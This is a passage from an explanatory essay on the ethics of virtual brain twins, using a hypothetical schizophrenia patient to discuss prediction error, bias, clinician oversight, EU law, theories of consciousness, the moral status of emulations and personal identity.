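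Even a fairly good model would often be wrong about individuals. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients don't respond to a certain drug. A model correctly flags 30 of the 40 as non-responders, but also wrongly flags 15 of the 60 who would respond. A third of the 45 patients it flags would then have done well on a drug that their doctors now avoid. The Human Brain Project's *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP* acknowledged that prediction accurate enough for individual patients was still "quite some way off".

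These errors may also affect some patients more than others. Comerci and colleagues explain that a twin's predictions would draw on data from other patients with the same condition as well as on the person's own scans. Those data will tend to leave out patients who are too agitated to lie still in a scanner, too ill to consent, or living far from a research hospital. If Ines belongs to one of these groups, her twin may be less reliable without looking any different. To check for such bias, developers need to know patients' ethnicity and other sensitive details. CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate* describes a proposal to widen the use of such data for this purpose, and the EU's data protection bodies asked for safeguards on it. Using these details puts patients' privacy at risk, but leaving the model unchecked may not be safer for Ines.

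The usual safeguard is that a doctor makes the final decision. EBRAINS's *Co-creating the Virtual Brain Twin* reports that participants at a workshop on the schizophrenia project agreed that the twin should support clinicians and not give automated recommendations. This helps only if the psychiatrist has the time, training and authority to disagree with the software. Leaving the decision to a doctor can also make it unclear who is responsible. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a therapist who is blamed for following a model while the vendor insists that the judgement was the therapist's. A record of what the model predicted, what Ines said and why the doctor chose as she did would make it easier to find out what went wrong.

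### A forecast of decline

Ines might also learn something about her future from a twin. In Barnhart's example, researchers build a twin of a patient with a raised risk of Parkinson's disease, using the patient's genome, medical history and recordings of night-time breathing. The twin detects the disease and predicts a severe onset in about ten years, and the patient can explore a virtual image of the future brain. Expecting to lose reasoning and independence, the patient comes to see that future self as having less dignity and considers choosing a date for assisted death.

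Barnhart argues that a forecast of illness can change how people value themselves long before the illness does. He doesn't say whether they are right to respond this way. He wants clinics to control how they present such forecasts, prepare patients for the emotional effects during consent, and offer counselling. His case is hypothetical, and no one has shown that a brain twin can forecast Parkinson's ten years ahead. People already face the same problem with genetic tests for Huntington's disease. A twin could make it worse by adding a vivid picture, which may look more certain than a probability, and by letting patients rerun their future under different treatments.

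A prediction of repeated relapses could lead Ines to give up a degree she could have finished. Losing her studies might then contribute to a relapse, which would make the forecast seem correct. Her doctors should ask whether she wants a long-term forecast, especially since she agreed to the scan to choose a drug.

Barnhart builds a broader theory on such cases, using the philosopher David Kirchhoffer's distinction between the absolute dignity that all humans have and the contingent dignity that depends on self-worth and recognition from others. Kirchhoffer and a colleague had argued that donated tissue has no dignity of its own but that handling it involves the donor's. Barnhart says the same of twins, which he calls symbols of the patient's dignity. Critics of dignity as a concept argue that it adds little to respect for autonomy. They have a point about the Parkinson's case, since anyone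 who cared about the patient's autonomy and welfare would recommend the same counselling.

Dignity matters more after death, when Ines can no longer make choices. The GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data, though member states may pass their own rules. Barnhart summarises earlier work in which he, Comerci and Braun argue that the right treatment of a leftover twin depends on what it is. If it only stood in for the person, they argue, an institution may archive, reuse or delete it fairly freely. If it was an extension of the person, they call for strict limits on access and reuse, and even for a ritual when someone destroys it. Today's brain twins only stand in for the person, so a ritual seems excessive. Ines could still state in advance whether researchers may keep her twin, and her relatives have an interest in any genetic data stored with it.

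### What the schizophrenia project has found

Ethicists at the University of Bonn have led the Virtual Brain Twin project's work on many of these problems. At a workshop in Madrid, described in EBRAINS's *First Design Co-Lab within the Virtual Brain Twin Project*, they named dignity, autonomy, integrity, privacy and responsibility as the project's main ethical concerns. They asked how far people with schizophrenia can share in decisions about treatment, how to balance their privacy against researchers' need for data, and who should weigh the risks. Patients, relatives, psychiatrists and scientists took part. In September 2025, the team was developing two ethical frameworks for collecting, storing and using brain data, according to EBRAINS's *Virtual Brain Twin Consortium Meeting* (2025).

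At the Bonn workshop in April 2026, participants asked for clear results, training for clinicians and robust validation. These requests are sensible, but they don't resolve hard cases, such as a patient who rejects the drug the model recommends. On CORDIS, the project mentions interviews and an ethics framework in line with the AI Act, which it says "de-risks clinical deployment". The public deliverables listed there include neither the framework nor any findings from the interviews, so outsiders can't yet tell what patients said or whether it changed the design.

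The European Patients' Forum's *AI Survey Report 2026* (2026) gives a rough idea of what patients might want. It collected 874 responses from patients and their representatives, who were hopeful about AI in healthcare but wanted safeguards, transparency and a part in its development. The survey was not about brain twins, and people with psychosis may have different concerns, particularly if doctors have treated them against their will.

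### European advice and law

On 8 September 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on neuro-AI, meaning systems that combine AI with technologies for monitoring or influencing the brain. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* sets out the statement's central argument that protecting each person's data is too narrow an aim, because devices, cloud services, models and business practices together form an infrastructure that can collect brain data in one setting and reuse it in another. The group concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and it wants rules proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities.

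ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's recommendations. The group wants EU data protection law to define and strengthen protection for neurodata and for inferences drawn from them, which would help with Ines's fitted parameters. It also wants protection against disproportionate control when others use such data to make consequential decisions, which would cover the insurer. Its other recommendations are responsible development of brain foundation models, public-interest bodies able to govern these infrastructures, and a review of whether existing EU rules fit neuro-AI. These recommendations have no legal force until lawmakers act on them.

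FIZ Karlsruhe (2026) reports that a European network on sharing neuroimaging data objected to draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, arguing that the board's test for what counts as scientific research could interfere with scientific freedom. If such rules made ordinary data sharing too difficult, the models would also be trained on data from fewer kinds of patient.

The GDPR already restricts important decisions about Ines's treatment that rest solely on automated processing. This restriction does not apply if a psychiatrist makes a real choice. But in 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and a clinic that always followed its model might face the same argument.

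The EU's AI Act will add duties for the manufacturer. Software that guides the choice of a drug is normally a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. If such a device uses AI, the Act classes it as high-risk. The manufacturer will have to manage risks, check the data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it, taking into account their tendency to trust machines too much. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

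The schizophrenia project's trial in Marseille and Munich should start more than a year before August 2028, so its patients will depend on ethics committees, medical-device law and the GDPR. Even after that date, the Act won't give Ines a right to an explanation of individual decisions, because that right covers a separate list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. She would have to rely on data protection law, national patients' rights and a psychiatrist willing to explain why the model favoured a drug she had already tried.

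## Could a brain simulation be conscious, or be the same person?

The risks discussed so far are to Ines. If a brain simulation could have experiences of its own, researchers could also wrong the simulation. Philosophers use the term phenomenal consciousness for subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or be in pain. Anything that can feel pain has an interest in avoiding it, so most ethicists would grant it moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. There is little reason to worry that today's brain twins are conscious, but a full replica is a harder case because leading theories of consciousness conflict on whether it would be.

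### What the main theories imply about today's twins

In its simplest form, the Virtual Epileptic Patient uses only 324 numbers, two for each brain region, to describe its whole state at any moment. An 18-by-18-pixel greyscale image contains the same number of values.

A model's size alone doesn't determine whether it is conscious, but the main theories of consciousness also count against today's twins being conscious. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) describes several of these theories. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once, which can use it to reason and decide. A twin's long-range connections carry only levels of average activity, which don't represent sights or sounds, and the twin has no systems that could use such information. Higher-order theories require the brain to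 represent its own mental states, and attention schema theory requires it to have a simplified model of its own attention. A twin contains no model of itself. In predictive processing theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. A twin has no senses, and the program that compares its output with the patient's recordings runs outside the model.

Other researchers tie consciousness more closely to biology. In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) point to the brain's chemistry, which involves perhaps a thousand types of cell and up to hundreds of signalling molecules. They also stress emotion and reward, which make some things good for a living body and others bad. The schizophrenia twins include dopamine, but only as a number that changes other numbers. They have no body to keep alive, so nothing can be good or bad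 for them.

These theories disagree about a great deal, so their agreement on this point is some evidence that it is correct. Evers and Salles object to an engineering definition that calls a digital twin "living" and "always aware" of the physical world, since a digital model is neither alive nor sentient. Deleting a brain twin doesn't hurt it, though the laboratory may lose useful data.

### Simulating the activity that accompanies consciousness

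In *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018) asked what a much larger simulation could do. They hoped to help patients in a coma or a vegetative state. Doctors need to know how much consciousness these patients still have. Neuroscientists look for the neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of brain processes that is sufficient, under the right conditions, for a particular experience or for being conscious at all.

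The 2018 paper concludes that simulating consciousness seems possible in principle, but that it differs from simulating the correlates of consciousness. Researchers can already simulate some of these correlates. When a person becomes aware of a stimulus, a surge of activity called ignition spreads through the brain about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appears. Computer models have reproduced this surge since the early 2000s. They help explain how it arises, but that is no reason to think the models are aware of anything.

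A correlation between brain activity and conscious experience can have several explanations. The activity might cause the experience, the two might be aspects of one process, or both might depend on something else. A modeller who doesn't know which explanation is right can't tell whether a simulation includes whatever produces the experience. Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers therefore think that simulating consciousness itself would require a better theory of it.

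They also give a weaker argument based on patients. In one test, a patient whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative showed brain activity like that of healthy people, while many clearly conscious patients did not. They infer that consciousness is too complex to reduce to its correlates. But the test may simply miss some conscious people.

Their distinction between a "type" and a "token" simulation matters more for twins. A token simulation copies one specific object, whereas a type simulation constructs a typical one. Parts of the brain change their properties as they interact, and the interactions appear random. Modellers can work out the general regularities and simulate a course the activity might take, but not the course it takes in a particular brain. The noise term in a brain network model has a similar effect. If a team runs a patient's model twice with different random numbers, it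 gets two different histories of activity, and the patient's brain will almost certainly follow neither.

This limits how well a simulation can serve as a twin, which is supposed to represent one person. The limit is often tolerable in the clinic, where a surgeon wants to know how seizures tend to spread through a patient's brain, not what that brain will do at a particular moment. It is a much greater problem for anyone who hopes to copy a person. If a simulation of a typical brain became conscious, it would be a new subject without the patient's memories. Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers hope that researchers might eventually train a generic simulated brain to become a specific person's, but nobody knows how to do that.

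### Would a full replica be conscious?

A full replica would fill most of the gaps that count against today's twins. It would include the patient's memories and her brain's models of itself, and engineers could give it a simulated body. The neuroscientist Yadin Dudai and Kathinka Evers discussed such simulations in *To Simulate or Not to Simulate* (2014). According to Medical Xpress's *Brain simulation raises questions* (2014), they thought that whether a simulation could be conscious depended on what consciousness is. A computer might have it if organisation alone is enough, but can never have it if biological matter is required.

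Functionalists think that the right causal organisation is enough for consciousness. On their view, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to fear, avoidance and complaints. A silicon system with the same causal organisation as a person in pain would therefore also be in pain.

In a thought experiment that supports this view, surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with an artificial part that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. Her other neurons carry on as before, and so does she. The surgeons continue until no biological neurons are left. Reducing Suffering's *Which computations do I care about* argues that she couldn't tell the difference. If her experience had faded during the process, she would still sincerely insist that it hadn't.

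The philosopher Ned Block disagreed. Elamrani explains that Block imagined a hundred billion people who each play the part of one neuron and exchange radio signals in the pattern of a human brain. Block found it implausible that the crowd would have an experience of its own. Functionalists can answer that a person looking at billions of brain cells would not guess that they were conscious either.

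In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) offer a more precise challenge based on integrated information theory. The theory starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and holds that a physical system can have them only if the system as a whole constrains its own past and future states more than its parts do separately. Φ (phi) measures the difference.

A simplified version of the calculation uses two switches, each either on or off. At every step, each switch copies the other's previous position. Anyone who knows the pair's current state can therefore work out its previous state, which narrows four possibilities to one and provides 2 bits of information. When each switch is considered separately, with random signals in place of its partner's, its current position provides no information about its previous one. The whole therefore has 2 bits that its parts lack, and Φ is 2. If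 each switch copied its own previous position instead, the switches considered separately would provide both bits, and Φ would be 0.

An ordinary computer can simulate the linked switches, but the two numbers that represent them in memory don't act on each other, because a processor reads one number and then writes another. Tononi and Koch therefore apply the theory to the physical transistors, whatever program the computer is running. They suspect that the computer would count as many tiny systems with very low Φ, so even a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. They compare this to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The same reasoning applies to today's digital twins.

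This is probably the best reply to functionalism, because it accepts that causal organisation matters but denies that a simulation has the right kind. Functionalists can respond that a simulated calculation, unlike a simulated star, is a real calculation. The question is then whether consciousness is more like calculation or mass. As Farisco and colleagues note, integrated information theory does allow consciousness in a neuromorphic computer, whose physical parts are connected like neurons. On this theory, the same replica could be conscious on one machine but not on another, even if it gave the same answers on both.

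That result leads to the best reply to integrated information theory. Tononi and Koch accept that, within a time limit, a network without feedback loops can reproduce the behaviour of one with them. They conclude that a loop-free imitation of a human brain would be a "perfect" zombie, which behaves like a person and feels nothing. But reporting an experience is also behaviour, so the zombie would give the same reports as the person. Critics argue that experiments relying on such reports therefore could not tell the two apart or show that feedback loops are necessary for consciousness.

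Tononi and Koch want to test the theory in people first and then extend it to machines. They cite experiments in which researchers stimulated the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measured the complexity of the response. In every person tested, the complexity fell when they lost consciousness in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. This is good evidence that consciousness depends on complex interaction within the brain. But functionalists would expect the same result, since a brain also stops working normally when its regions stop interacting normally. In a living patient, the hardware and the organisation change together, so these experiments can't show which of them matters.

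Farisco and colleagues take a middle position, ruling out the replication of human consciousness in a machine for now but not other forms of consciousness. They are writing mainly about AI, and some of their arguments are weaker when applied to a full replica. About half of a person's synapses form after birth, under the influence of experience, and most AI has no comparable history, but a replica would copy the connections that the patient's experience had shaped. They also suggest that consciousness may have evolved because brains are slow and have limited capacity, while a computer can do the same tasks without being conscious. A faithful replica, however, would also copy the brain's limits.

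Dudai and Evers argued that a realistic simulation has to include the body and the person's experience. People have vivid dreams while lying still, so consciousness doesn't require moment-by-moment action in the world. But a dreaming brain still exchanges signals with a living body, and nobody knows whether a simulated body would be an adequate substitute.

Evers and Farisco now prefer to ask which kind of consciousness a system might have. In *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* (2024), Evers, Farisco and colleagues call for a multidimensional approach. Farisco and colleagues describe four stages, from minimal consciousness to the reflective kind that children develop between the ages of about three and five. They think artificial systems might reach the minimal stage and perhaps have some features of the next. That could be enough to matter morally, since they also place a preterm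 foetus of 25 to 30 weeks at the minimal stage and think it would perceive pain.

### If a replica could suffer

If a replica could suffer, failed treatments in simulation could harm it. A faithful replica of a patient with severe depression would also be depressed, and every failed drug would prolong its misery. Modellers also run simulations many times. Repeating an estimate 100 times, as in one version of the epilepsy procedure, might create 100 conscious subjects whom the team would later delete.

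It isn't clear how to count repeated runs of a conscious simulation. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) asks whether running exactly the same conscious life N times has N times the value of running it once, or only the same value. The same question arises for suffering. But a team that tests a different dose in each run creates different experiences, so it could not excuse the later runs by calling them repeats.

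Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers have to adjust her by trial and error, and for part of that time her mind resembles that of someone who is dreaming or psychotic. If the case is realistic, a team could harm many damaged minds before producing one working replica. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems.

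In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed a precautionary "principle of analogy", under which researchers should treat emulated animals as they would real ones. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that people would probably not agree on whether software can suffer, and that there was no easy way to prove it. He therefore favoured a "better safe than sorry" strategy, in which researchers assume that the emulation may feel as much as the animal and avoid causing it pain.

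But if emulated mice feel nothing, rules to protect them could delay research that would have spared real mice and helped real patients. Simulated painkillers would not always solve the problem, because a team studying chronic pain can't switch off the state it is studying.

The rule also needs a threshold, and the number of neurons would be a poor one. Bradley and Saad mention a 2021 simulation of a cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, most of the number in a human brain, which took ten minutes to simulate one second of activity. Yet Tononi and Koch report that patients who lose nearly all of their cerebellum do not complain of any loss of consciousness. Matching the precautions to the evidence of consciousness would make more sense. Today's twins would need none for their own sake, while a detailed emulation of a whole mouse brain might need the same review as an animal experiment.

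Bartlomiej Chomanski argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) that the vulnerability of conscious emulations is a problem more for institutional design than for individual ethics. A careful researcher can avoid hurting an emulation but can't stop the next owner from copying, editing or erasing it. Sandberg's rule would therefore need institutions to enforce it.

Building less detailed models is a simpler way to avoid these problems, which is why Evers and Salles see limited fidelity as a possible virtue. Modellers then have a moral as well as a practical reason to include only the detail that a medical question requires.

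The approach works well for epilepsy because doctors can predict where a seizure will spread without modelling how it feels. It may work less well in psychiatry, where patients often want relief from an experience, such as hearing voices. Current schizophrenia models avoid the problem by representing brain activity and relating it to symptoms. If these models proved too crude to predict which drug would help, researchers might want to model more of the process that produces the voices. On a functionalist view, this would bring the model closer to being able to suffer from hearing them.

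### Two candidates for one person

Suppose a hospital in the distant future makes a full replica of Ines's brain while she sleeps, and the replica is conscious. In the morning, Ines wakes up in bed and the replica wakes up in a simulated room. Both remember Ines's childhood and her decision to have the scan, and each believes she is Ines.

They can't both be right. If the woman in bed and the replica are each the person who fell asleep, they must be the same person as each other. But by lunchtime the woman in bed has a headache and the replica does not, and one person can't both have a headache and not have one at the same time. Either could also die while the other lived on. At most one of them is the original Ines, however similar they are.

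On psychological-continuity views, a person survives if someone later has memories, beliefs and intentions that derive from hers in the right way. The replica seems to qualify as well as the woman in bed does, so defenders of these views must add a condition to avoid the contradiction. Some philosophers say that continuity preserves identity only if it doesn't branch. Ines would then cease to exist when the hospital switched on the replica, even though nothing had happened to her body or brain, and she would have survived if the replica had stayed off. Others require the memories to have their normal cause, a continuing brain, which makes the woman in bed Ines.

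The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people should care about psychological continuity rather than identity. Ines could have that continuity with two later people. If she were dying, the replica might give her much of what she wanted from survival, even if it wasn't strictly her.

Biological views hold that Ines is a human organism and survives for as long as that organism stays alive. The woman in bed is therefore Ines. The replica is not an organism, so it could never be her, even if she died during the scan and it carried on with all her plans. Critics imagine surgeons moving Ines's cerebrum, the part of the brain that stores most of her memories, into another body. Most people feel that she would go with it, even if her old body stayed alive.

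Kent suggests that future discoveries might change the debate, as genetics changed the understanding of fatherhood. Before genetics, people could reasonably have thought that a child's father was simply the man who accepted the role and whom others treated as the father. The discovery of DNA then added a further fact that many people, though not all, consider important. Although no such fact is known today about personal identity, a science of consciousness might likewise show that a person can have only one successor, or that an emulation on a standard computer does not share the identity of the original.

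The hospital could decide how to treat the replica without settling this debate. If she can suffer, it is wrong to hurt her without a good reason, whether or not she is Ines. And because she and the woman in bed are two different people, neither can consent to an experiment on the other. The replica remembers agreeing to the scan, but she could change her mind, as any research volunteer can. If Ines asks the hospital to delete a twin of the kind built today, nobody is worse off, but deleting a conscious replica would end someone else's life.
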